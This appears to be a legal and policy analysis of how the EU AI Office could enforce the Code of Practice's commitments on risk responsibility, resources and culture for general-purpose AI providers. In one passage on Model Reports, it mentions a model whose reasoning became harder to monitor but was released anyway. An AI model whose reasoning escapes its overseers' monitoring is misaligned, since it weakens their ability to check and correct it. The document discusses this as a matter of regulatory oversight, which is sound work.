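# Enforcing risk culture commitments by AI providers under the EU AI Act

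## The regulator, the providers and the Code of Practice

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. One chapter sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and software agents. A company can show that it meets those duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter promise, among other things, to assign responsibility within the company for the most serious risks, to fund that work and to "promote a healthy risk culture". Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to investigate and fine these companies. Whether it could use these powers to enforce the promise about culture depends first on which companies have made the promise and what legal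 weight it carries.

### Which models and companies the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different downstream products. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 2 covers providers even if they are based outside the EU, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

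Every provider has some duties under Article 53, mainly to document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A much smaller group has heavier duties because its models pose systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

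Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its training computation exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the model stays in the category if the Commission rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Providers that make a model's weights free to download are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties.

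Soder and Prović (2025) reported in the policy brief *From Code to Compliance* that the Code's drafters expected 5 to 15 providers to be covered at any given time, while about 33 models already exceeded the computation threshold in July 2025. They saw a discrepancy between these figures, but it is smaller than it looks because the first counts companies and the second counts models, and a leading developer usually has several models on the market.

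Under Article 55(1), the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail or misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
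- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

This list does not mention culture, budgets or lines of responsibility. The closest legal basis is the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, since a company whose staff ignore or bury warnings will probably assess its risks badly. Article 56(2) also calls for codes of practice to cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" for managing systemic risk, which gave the drafters some room to write about how a company organises itself.

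It is arguable how far the Act covers a provider's handling of a model before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before market release from the Act's scope, but the duty to assess and mitigate risks extends to those that stem from development. Much of a company's risk culture shows before release, when staff decide whether a model is ready.

### The AI Office and the Commission

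The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises these providers. Under Article 3(47), every reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. In practice, the Office's staff read the documents and talk to the companies, while the Commission makes formal decisions, such as fines and orders. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act but play a minor part in supervising models. Member states are represented on the European AI Board, whose opinion the Commission must take into account when it assesses a code.

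So far the relationship between the AI Office and providers has been cooperative. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the "technical compliance dialogues" that the AI Office has held with providers since August 2025 as the European Commission's first tool of choice. The Commission expects to continue and intensify them. The formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

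Soder and Prović argued earlier that the Code's success would depend on political will and on the AI Office's capacity to enforce it. Legislators have since partly addressed capacity. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act to require that the AI Office have adequate resources for enforcement. This requirement applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum.

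### The Code and its signatories

The Code exists because the Act's duties are broad. Soder and Prović explain that legislators wrote them that way so that they would not go out of date, and would normally have left the detail to European standards bodies. Because those bodies can take years, the AI Office organised a quicker process. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text, and more than 1,000 participants from industry, academia, civil society and governments commented over four rounds. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May. The Commission and the AI Board then confirmed that it is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance.

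The Code of Practice has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to the Article 53 duties and concern all providers. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories of this chapter draw up a Safety and Security Framework describing how they assess and mitigate systemic risk, and they proceed with a model only if they have judged the risks acceptable. They also send the AI Office a report on each model. Commitment 8 of this chapter contains the promises on responsibility, resources and culture.

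Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) put the number of first signatories at about 26 on 1 August 2025. By 9 September 2026, the list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was down to 21 companies that had signed the Code and one that had signed a single chapter. The 21 include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as much smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha, Fastweb and Pleias.

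Not every signatory of the Code has to meet Commitment 8. Under Article 56(7), a provider without systemic-risk models may limit its adherence to the Article 53 duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that such a provider can also choose to adhere to the Safety and Security chapter. If it does, it should specify which of its models are covered. The risk culture commitment therefore matters mainly for the few signatories with frontier models.

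xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the one that signed a single chapter. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported the decision on 31 July 2025. For transparency and copyright xAI has to prove compliance in some other way, but on systemic risk it has made the same promises as OpenAI or Google, the one on culture included.

Meta is the most prominent company to refuse. It announced before the first list came out that it would not sign, and it was still not on the list in September 2026. The online wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, none of which is on the September list either. Any of these companies that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". But because they never promised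 the Commission a healthy risk culture, the AI Office cannot hold them to one in the way it might hold a signatory.

### What a signature is worth in law

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider may do it at any time. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow a provider that signs to rely on the Code "to demonstrate compliance" with its duties until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request.

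Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), companies that comply with a harmonised standard receive a presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. The authority must then assume that they comply unless it can prove otherwise. Companies that follow a code do not receive this presumption, although commentary on the Code sometimes says they do. The drafters wrote into the Code's objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Soder and Prović therefore overstate the Code's effect when they write that it should ensure legal certainty for providers. The European Commission is more accurate in offering signatories only "more legal certainty" than they would have by other methods.

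Adherence to the Code is therefore separate from compliance with the Act's legal duties. A signatory could follow every measure in the Code and still break the law, for instance if its risk assessment missed a danger it should have caught. A signatory that quietly drops a measure does not break the Act by that fact alone, but it weakens its own evidence of compliance. On a natural reading of Article 55(2), which refers to providers "who do not adhere", it would have to show by other means that it meets the duty.

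The Code may matter more in day-to-day supervision than this suggests. When the European Commission (2025) invited companies to sign, it announced that its enforcement for signatories would focus on monitoring their adherence to the Code. Signing offers a company predictability and less paperwork, but it also gives the AI Office reason to check the company's own promises first, including the vague ones.

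### How the Digital Omnibus changed the status of codes

Until July 2026, Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to give the Code more force by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under the scrutiny of the member states. Approval would have given the Code "a general validity within the Union", a phrase the Act never defined. On one plausible reading, the Code would then have become the only accepted yardstick for every provider, including Meta.

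The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal act. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, monitors how well it achieves its objectives and publishes its conclusion on whether the code is adequate. The European Union's legislators explained in recital 41 that a formal act of approval is not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

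Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, as the text from Osborne Clarke shows, although the procedure for approving one has been removed. Recital 41 points to the likely solution, which is that providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, evidently in error for Article 55(2).) A recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot change its wording, so the word "approved" leaves a little room for dispute. Few providers would gain from raising one, because without an approved code they would all have to prove compliance some other way.

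The remaining route to binding rules is Article 56(9), which lets the Commission set common rules for the Article 53 and 55 duties if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. For the present Code, the Commission would have to reverse its favourable assessment. Unless it does, it cannot use Article 56 to make the culture measure binding on companies that have not signed the Code.

### When the duties and powers apply

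The duties came into effect a year before the powers to enforce them, and older models have longer to comply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties under Articles 53 and 55, for models placed on the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

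The 2027 date comes from the artificialintelligenceact.eu overview, which predates the Digital Omnibus. It appears to still apply, because when the European Commission described in August 2026 what the Omnibus had postponed, it named only the rules for high-risk AI systems. Those rules are a different part of the Act and cover uses such as biometric identification.

The extra time matters less for risk culture than for testing or documentation, which are done for each model separately, so a provider can cite an older model's age as a reason for delay. Risk culture is shared across the company. A provider that has placed even one new model with systemic risk on the EU market since August 2025 already has Article 55 duties for that model, and the same managers and staff are usually responsible for its older models too.

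## What providers promise on responsibility, resources and culture

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides Commitment 8 into three measures. Measure 8.1 covers who in the company is responsible for systemic risk, Measure 8.2 the resources these people have, and Measure 8.3 the culture they work in. The commitment becomes less precise with each measure. Measure 8.1 takes up more than a page and includes a detailed checklist, while Measure 8.3 consists of one sentence and a list of examples.

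The drafters cite Article 55(1) and recital 114 of the AI Act in support of the whole commitment. The recital gives accountability and governance processes as examples of how a provider might manage risk. This reasonably supports Measures 8.1 and 8.2, but it supports Measure 8.3 only if culture counts as part of governance.

### Responsibility (Measure 8.1)

Under Measure 8.1, signatories define four responsibilities for managing systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". For each responsibility, the checklist describes an arrangement that counts as fulfilling it. In the table, "board" means the Code's "management body in its supervisory function", and "senior executives" means the same body "in its executive function". Smaller companies are small and medium enterprises and small mid-caps, the next size up.

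| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it under the checklist | Lighter version for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Mainly one board member |
| Ownership | Managing the risks, the measures against them and the response to serious incidents | Senior executives who also run the activities that may create the risk, such as the head of research or product, with operational managers under them | None |
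| Support and monitoring | Supporting and monitoring the company's risk processes, which includes conducting risk assessments | At least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research, product development or similar core business | At least one senior executive with this task, and no explicit bar on other roles |
| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the risk processes are adequate | A suitable party, such as the head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or equivalent and, as appropriate, outside assurance | The board periodically assesses the processes itself, for example by approving the company's assessment of its Framework |

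If a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, the head of research would be responsible for managing that risk and for the safeguards, and team leads would handle their parts of the work. A chief risk officer would assess the risk and monitor whether the safeguards keep working. Internal audit would check whether the whole process is adequate and report to a board committee. This division between managers, a separate risk function and internal auditors resembles the "three lines" model common in banking.

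Signatories spread the four responsibilities over five levels: the board or another independent body, senior executives, operational teams, internal assurance providers and external ones such as third-party auditors. They include the two kinds of assurance provider only "if available", and the allocation has to suit the company's structure and complexity. A large company with no internal audit function could therefore meet the basic measure, but it would meet the checklist only if it had something equivalent.

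The checklist is strictest about the executive who supports and monitors risk management. This person "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. A head of product is badly placed to judge a risk assessment that could delay a launch. The drafters did, however, give ownership of the risk to the people who run research and product, presumably because they control the work that creates it.

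This separation of roles does not settle whom the monitoring executive reports to, who sets their bonus or who can dismiss them, and it gives them no power to stop a release. A signatory still satisfies it if its chief risk officer reports to the chief executive, who also sets their bonus and can dismiss them. The separation appears in the checklist but not in the body of the measure, so a large signatory whose head of research also monitors risk has not automatically failed Measure 8.1. However, it can no longer rely on the checklist and would have to show in some other way that its responsibilities are clear.

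If a signatory follows the whole checklist, the measure "is presumed to be fulfilled". The benefit is limited because the presumption covers adherence to only one measure of the code, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of national and EU rules, states that the code "cannot discharge a duty".

The AI Office has to use judgement when it checks these commitments. Executives have to be "suitable", internal assurance activities have to be "appropriate", and the arrangement as a whole has to be appropriate for the risks of the company's models. If a board's risk committee met once a year while the company released a new frontier model every two months, the AI Office could reasonably argue that the committee did not meet this standard. But most of the facts it would need are simple, such as who holds which post and what else that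 person runs. Measure 1.1 also requires signatories to describe in their Framework how they allocate responsibility, so the company has to commit itself in writing.

### Resources (Measure 8.2)

Responsibility means little without staff, money and information. Under Measure 8.2, signatories ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to the people who hold responsibilities under Measure 8.1. The resources have to be appropriate for the systemic risks, and they include:

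- human resources;
- financial resources;
- access to information and knowledge;
- computational resources.

Computing power is on the list because much safety work consists of running the model. Testers may need to ask it thousands of questions or let it work for hours on a simulated cyberattack, which takes up chips the company could otherwise use for training or for paying customers. Even a well-staffed safety team cannot test much without enough computing power. Access to information matters most for the monitoring executive and the auditors, who depend on what the research teams show them.

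Signatories commit to "allocating appropriate resources" in the opening text of Commitment 8, so they promise more than board oversight of spending, which is all the measure might seem to require if read alone. The measure sets no minimum headcount, share of the budget or share of computing power. But the resources have to match the risks, so a company would need to explain a safety budget that stayed flat while its models became much more dangerous.

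Resource allocation is probably the easiest of the three measures to document after the fact. Large companies already keep budgets, staffing plans and records of computing use, and board minutes should show whether directors discussed them. Outsiders see almost none of these records. Companies sometimes announce how large a safety team is or what share of computing power it will get, but that does not show what the team actually received.

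### The two promises in the culture measure

Signatories make two promises of different scope in the first sentence of Measure 8.3. They will "promote a healthy risk culture" and "take appropriate measures to ensure" that the people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1 take a "reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk".

The promise to promote a healthy culture concerns the whole company. It is a promise of effort, since a company can promote a healthy culture and fail to get one. Measure 8.3 does not define a healthy culture or set a threshold for one. A signatory that did nothing would plainly break the promise, but it is hard to say how much promotion is enough.

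The promise about responsible staff covers fewer people but is more demanding. The word "ensure" points to a result, although the company promises only appropriate measures towards it. The Code's glossary ties "appropriate" to what is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so token measures would not be enough. Under Measure 8.1, the heads of research and product are the natural people to hold responsibility for risk, so the company must take measures to ensure that they, as well as the safety team, approach risk in a reasoned and balanced way.

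"Reasoned" suggests that these people can give grounds for their decisions, and a written record would show whether they did. "Balanced" is harder to define. It rules out an executive who approves every release without scrutiny, and arguably also a risk officer who objects to every release whatever the evidence. The most useful evidence for the AI Office would be the papers from a few difficult decisions, showing what the risk assessment found, who disagreed, and why the company went ahead or held back. Measure 10.1 helps because signatories agree to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation so that they can show the AI Office that they follow the Code.

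### The seven indicators

Seven "examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture" follow this sentence. The drafters did not specify what records a company should keep for them. The middle column of the table below lists the records that would normally show each indicator, and the last column lists what a journalist, researcher or customer without legal powers could check.

| Indicator in Measure 8.3 | Record that would show it | What an outsider could verify |
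|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaders set the tone, for example by clearly communicating the Framework to staff | Messages to all staff, recordings of meetings, training material | Little: executives' public statements, but not what they tell staff |
| 2. Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them | Minutes of release decisions, written objections and the replies to them | Almost nothing, unless current or former staff speak out |
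| 3. Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment | Bonus criteria, promotion rules, reporting lines, performance reviews | Some of the reporting lines, if published; rarely the bonus criteria |
| 4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the Framework | Questionnaires, response rates, results by team and year | Only what the company chooses to publish |
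| 5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately | A log of reports with dates, decisions and outcomes | Total numbers at best, if published |
| 6. The company informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes it readily available | Dated notices to staff and the policy itself | A good deal: anyone can read a policy on a website, and workers can confirm the yearly notice |
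| 7. The company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks | Personnel files, dismissal and settlement agreements, legal correspondence | Court cases and public complaints; their absence proves little |

The indicators that are easiest to verify reveal the least about culture. Any company can post a whistleblower policy and send a yearly email about it. What most people would mean by a healthy risk culture has much more to do with whether an engineer can tell the head of research that a model is not ready without ending their career. The evidence for that is in meeting minutes, pay rules and personnel files, all of which the company controls.

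Indicator 4 is the only one based on what staff report, and it is among the more useful. A company can cite it only if it has surveyed its staff. Repeated surveys can show a trend, and a sharp drop in the share of staff willing to raise concerns would be hard to explain away. However, the company writes the questions, and people in a safety team of twelve may doubt that their answers are anonymous.

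Reports through internal channels are more ambiguous. If nobody used the channel for a year, staff may have had nothing to report, or they may have been afraid to speak up. Under the phrase "actively used", a lack of reports counts against the company, which is sensible in a large organisation testing dangerous capabilities. But a large number of reports could mean either that staff trust the channel or that the company has many problems. How the company handled the reports is therefore more informative than their number.

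Indicator 7 has the most detailed wording. Its examples of retaliation include termination, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and the creation of a hostile work environment. It protects "any person" with reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, which could include a contractor. But its most natural reading covers only information that reaches competent authorities. Someone who faces retaliation for raising a concern with their manager would have to rely on the vaguer indicators about open challenge and internal reports. Under one of its recitals, the Code does not affect whistleblower law, so these workers may have legal protection that the indicator does not mention.

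The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives some support for the indicators on leadership and incentives. It describes both as often relevant to how risk management policies operate in practice, and mentions that some developers have internal panels that deliberate on new systems. This makes leadership and incentives reasonable to assess, but it does not establish that companies that score well on them build safer models.

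Outside reviewers have had to rely mostly on what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has criteria for scoring these documents, and several resemble Measure 8.1: an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function involved in AI governance, and a board committee that oversees risk decisions. A framework meets the criterion for a "strong risk culture" if it contains either components such as risk training, safety drills and continuous updates, or just a commitment to build such a culture. The Code's seven indicators do not include safety drills, and the criterion does not mention staff surveys, so the same company could be judged differently under the two lists.

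### A checklist for responsibility, examples for culture

Unlike Measure 8.1, Measure 8.3 does not state when a signatory has done enough. Its indicators are only "examples" joined by "and/or", so a signatory need not meet all of them and may offer evidence of its own, such as records of safety drills.

This makes the measure harder to enforce. If a company has never surveyed its staff, the AI Office cannot conclude from that alone that the company has broken its promise. The Code treats even the absence of retaliation against whistleblowers only as a sign of a healthy culture, though most people would expect it to forbid retaliation outright. Retaliation would be strong evidence against the company, but the company never explicitly promised not to retaliate.

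The lack of a checklist is also a problem for companies. A signatory that meets all seven indicators gets no presumption that it has fulfilled Measure 8.3. Even if the policy is on the website and the survey results are good, the AI Office could still ask why the head of product overruled the risk team three times without giving reasons. Companies therefore have reason to keep more evidence than the indicators call for, especially about how they made their hardest decisions.

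The drafters probably had no good way to write an equivalent checklist for culture. A rule that a committee must exist is easy to state and roughly achieves its purpose. A rule that every company must hold four meetings a year about risk would be as easy to state, but companies could follow it without changing how people behave. The drafters instead wrote a standard that the AI Office has to apply case by case.

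### The drafts and the comments on them

The Code went through three drafts. The chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups presented the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in November 2024 and took written comments until 28 November. With the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they warned that an unchanged passage was not necessarily final, since they might not have dealt with it yet. Arguments from the drafting history therefore need caution, because a phrase's survival from one draft to the next does not show that the drafters considered it and chose to keep it.

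In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), the chairs focused on streamlining the structure, clarifying and simplifying the text, and adding essential details. Most of the detail in the final text of Commitment 8 is in Measure 8.1.

The final wording of Measure 8.3 also seems to come from more than one drafter. The first three indicators are broad and could come from a management handbook, while indicators 6 and 7 read like legal duties, with a yearly deadline and a list of forbidden acts. These two may well have started as a separate promise about whistleblowers that the drafters later moved into the culture measure. If so, the move weakened them, because a company can lack an indicator without breaking a promise.

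During the drafting, companies pressed for a simpler and less prescriptive Code, with fewer fixed duties to update documents and more freedom in how they use outside evaluators. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil society group that works on digital rights, objected to the list of systemic risks in the first draft. It argued that the list heavily favoured national security and "catastrophic" risks, without clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to them. It thought that prioritising these risks over more concrete harms would be a poor use of providers' limited capacities.

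CDT's objection is relevant to Commitment 8, although it was not about culture, because all three measures concern only systemic risk. Resources have to be appropriate for systemic risks, and the surveys measure whether staff feel able to raise concerns about those risks. An employee who warns that a model treats job applicants unfairly may get no help from Measure 8.3 unless the company has identified discrimination as a systemic risk of that model. A company could therefore handle warnings about biological weapons well and still ignore most of its staff's complaints.

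### The Commission's study of October 2026

On 28 October 2026, the Commission published a study on how to interpret Commitment 8. The EU Publications Office's catalogue lists DG CNECT, the directorate-general for digital policy, as the author and names no individuals. The AI Office is part of DG CNECT.

According to its abstract, DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers all three measures but focuses on Measure 8.1, "because the need for clarification is greatest here". Measure 8.1 is already the most detailed of the three, but the focus makes sense for a company that has to appoint people, set up committees and decide who reports to whom. For enforcement, Measure 8.3 is more uncertain.

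The study uses the standard methods of EU legal interpretation, considering the literal meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also draws on two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, which prefers readings that give a rule practical effect. These principles could conflict when applied to the culture measure. *Effet utile* favours a reading in which "promote" has some consequence, but proportionality weighs against requiring every conceivable survey and training course.

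On the text itself, the abstract supports a fairly strict reading:

- Under Measure 8.1, providers have to define and allocate all four responsibilities, and they must describe the allocation in their Frameworks.
- Under Measure 8.2, the people with these responsibilities have to receive appropriate resources, with the management bodies overseeing the allocation. Board oversight alone would not be enough.
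- Under Measure 8.3, providers have to promote a healthy risk culture and also take appropriate measures so that the responsible people approach risk in a reasoned and balanced way. DG CNECT thus keeps the two promises apart and limits the promise about a balanced approach to people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1.

The study also compares the three measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and makes recommendations based on the results. It gives providers a list of priorities for each measure, but a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1. Like the Code, the study therefore gives more detail on responsibility than on culture.

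The catalogue entry describes the study as a report with a legal analysis and practical recommendations, and does not present it as a Commission decision or official guidelines. Under one of the Code's recitals, signatories accept that the chapter is to be read in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. If the study is not such guidance, companies are free to disagree with it, but they would be unwise to ignore it because it comes from the same directorate-general as the staff who will read their Frameworks.

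## How the AI Office checks whether signatories keep to the Code

The AI Office does most of its supervision without making formal demands. Its staff read the documents that signatories have promised to send, raise questions in meetings and compare the answers with the Code. They rely on these documents and meetings more for checking risk culture commitments than for most others, because testing a model cannot show how a company treats an employee who argues against releasing it.

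### The legal basis for monitoring

Article 89(1) of the AI Act allows the AI Office to "take the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers of general-purpose AI models comply with the Act, "including their adherence to approved codes of practice". This text is quoted from *Article 89* in the online edition of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Article 89 does not list these actions. The power to force a company to answer requests for information comes instead from Article 91.

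The word "approved" in Article 89 raises the same difficulty as in Articles 53(4) and 55(2). The final text of the Digital Omnibus from the Council of the EU (2026) removes the procedure for approving a code but leaves Article 89 unchanged, so a provider could argue that there is no approved code for the AI Office to monitor adherence to.

This argument would probably not help a provider much. Article 89 mentions adherence only as one example of what the AI Office may monitor, and the general power to monitor compliance with the Act remains. A signatory uses the Code as its evidence of compliance, so the AI Office has to check adherence to judge that evidence. The new Article 56(6) also requires the Commission and the AI Board to monitor how far "the participants" achieve the objectives of codes of practice, and it does not use the word "approved".

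Recital 164 ties monitoring to providers' legal obligations (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 164*). The AI Office therefore has the strongest legal basis for asking about culture, for example about staff surveys, when it can connect the question to the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

Article 89(2) gives downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, a right to lodge complaints. They may notice that a model is unsafe or badly documented, but they rarely know how its developer decided to release it.

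### What signatories send unprompted

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits signatories to sending several documents on a fixed schedule. Each contains information relevant to Commitment 8, though none is a report on culture.

| Document | When the AI Office receives it | What it may reveal about responsibility, resources or culture |
|---|---|---|
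| Framework | Within five business days of the company's internal approval, and again after each update | Who is responsible for assessing and mitigating risk, and in outline what else the company does |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market | How the company decided to go ahead, and what resources its testers had |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of the company approving the update; at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions | What changed and why |
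| Serious incident report | First report 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | The chain of events, and later the root cause |

The AI Office sees the Framework without redactions. Signatories must approve it at least two weeks before they place the model on the market, so the AI Office should have it about a week before launch. Each update comes with a changelog that explains how and why the company changed the text. If a company deleted a promise to survey its staff, the AI Office would see the deletion and the stated reason.

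The Code is less clear about how much a Framework must say about culture. Measure 1.1 explicitly calls for a description of how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk, but it doesn't mention resources or culture. The Framework must also contain a "high-level description" of the company's processes and measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The Code's glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, counts the governance measures in Commitments 7 to 10 as risk mitigations. By that definition, promoting a healthy risk culture is a mitigation, so a Framework that omits it is incomplete.

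METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template that fits this reading. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (METR, 2025) is written from the viewpoint of a fictional developer, and any company may copy it freely. The November version has separate headings for appropriate resources and for a healthy risk culture. The template has no official status, and METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code. Even so, the template makes it harder for a signatory to argue that nobody expected a Framework to cover culture. But a "high-level" description can be short, so a company could probably satisfy Measure 1.1 with a paragraph.

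Model Reports reveal more about a signatory's actual behaviour because they concern particular decisions. Under Measure 7.2, a signatory describes how it decided to proceed with a model and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Under Measure 7.3, it describes the access and other resources that its internal evaluation teams received. The AI Office could compare several reports from the same company to see whether these teams received less access or fewer resources as the models became more capable.

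The Code does not require companies to report who disagreed with a release or what happened to their objections. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argued that the Code names the steps at which providers must disclose something but lets them decide what is relevant. One of her examples is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI disclosed that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released it anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. The decision may well have been defensible, but to judge the culture behind it, the AI Office would need to know whether the people responsible for monitoring had objected and whether anyone had answered them.

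Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life at which developers make such judgement calls. Providers would have to explain each choice but could choose as they liked. This would help the AI Office compare companies, although a company could still leave an internal dispute out of its explanation.

Incident reports might reveal such disputes. Signatories must report the chain of events that led "directly or indirectly" to a serious incident, which would arguably include an ignored warning from staff. But the root cause analysis focuses on the model's outputs and failed safeguards, so a company could complete it in good faith without discussing how its managers behaved.

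### The yearly assessment and the records behind it

Under Measure 1.3, signatories assess their own Framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market. They must assess it sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it no longer works or that they are no longer following it, for instance after a serious incident or near miss. A company that signed the Code in August 2025 and released a new model that autumn should have completed its first assessment by December 2026.

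The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the company considers whether its processes suit the risks of its models, now and over the next 12 months. For adherence, it records "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the last assessment. If these could happen again, it draws up a plan to prevent them.

The company checks its conduct against its own Framework and not directly against the Code, so how useful this exercise is for the culture measure depends on how specific the Framework is. A company that commits in its Framework to an anonymous staff survey every spring and skips one has to record this and explain why, but a company that writes only that it values openness will never have a departure to record. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to keep the passage on culture vague.

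The Code partly counteracts this by requiring each Framework to be "state-of-the-art". The term covers governance as well as technology, and the glossary defines it as going beyond accepted best practice. Once several companies commit to yearly surveys or to written replies to objections, a signatory whose Framework has only one general sentence about culture will have trouble meeting this standard. The AI Office can compare Frameworks because it receives one from every signatory.

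Signatories do not have to send the assessment itself. Measure 1.4 covers the Framework and its updates, so a company that records a departure but leaves the text of its Framework unchanged has nothing new to submit. The AI Office would have to ask for the assessment, and it can do so informally at first, because the records that signatories keep under Measure 10.1 are meant for such requests. Companies do not need to store these records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks.

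This arrangement saves companies paperwork, but it could weaken the evidence about their culture. The Code sets a retention period of at least ten years in its passage on technical documentation, such as descriptions of the model's architecture and evaluations. It is doubtful whether that period also covers records of key decisions, which the Code mentions only in the next passage. Chat messages and meeting notes about a disputed release are easy to lose, and a company that compiles its account two years later will tend to describe events as more orderly than its staff experienced them.

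### Technical compliance dialogues

When the AI Office has questions about a document, it usually discusses them with the provider in a technical compliance dialogue. The European Commission says these dialogues are meant to assess compliance and clarify questions in support of providers' efforts.

The AI Office can check the culture measure better through dialogue than through an exchange of documents. Suppose a Framework names a chief risk officer who monitors the company's risk processes. AI Office staff could ask when the officer last disagreed with the head of research, what the disagreement was about and how the company settled it. They would learn more from a specific answer than from a policy document, and if an executive could not recall any disagreement across several frontier releases, staff would have reason to ask further questions.

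Combining advice with inspection can also make companies less candid. A company that admits in a meeting that few of its engineers feel safe raising concerns may get useful advice, but it has also told its regulator about a possible breach. Companies will probably be franker about technical difficulties, which they all share, than about fear or conflict among their staff. The possibility that the regulator will use its formal powers gives companies a reason to cooperate but may also lead them to bring more lawyers.

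According to the European Commission, signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. The taskforce would be a natural place to agree on the questions for a staff survey or on what a Framework should include about culture. Common survey questions would let the AI Office compare companies, which is hard if each company designs its own survey.

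### What companies have published

The public sees less than the AI Office does. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A public summary that lacks detail is therefore weak evidence that the AI Office's version lacks it too.

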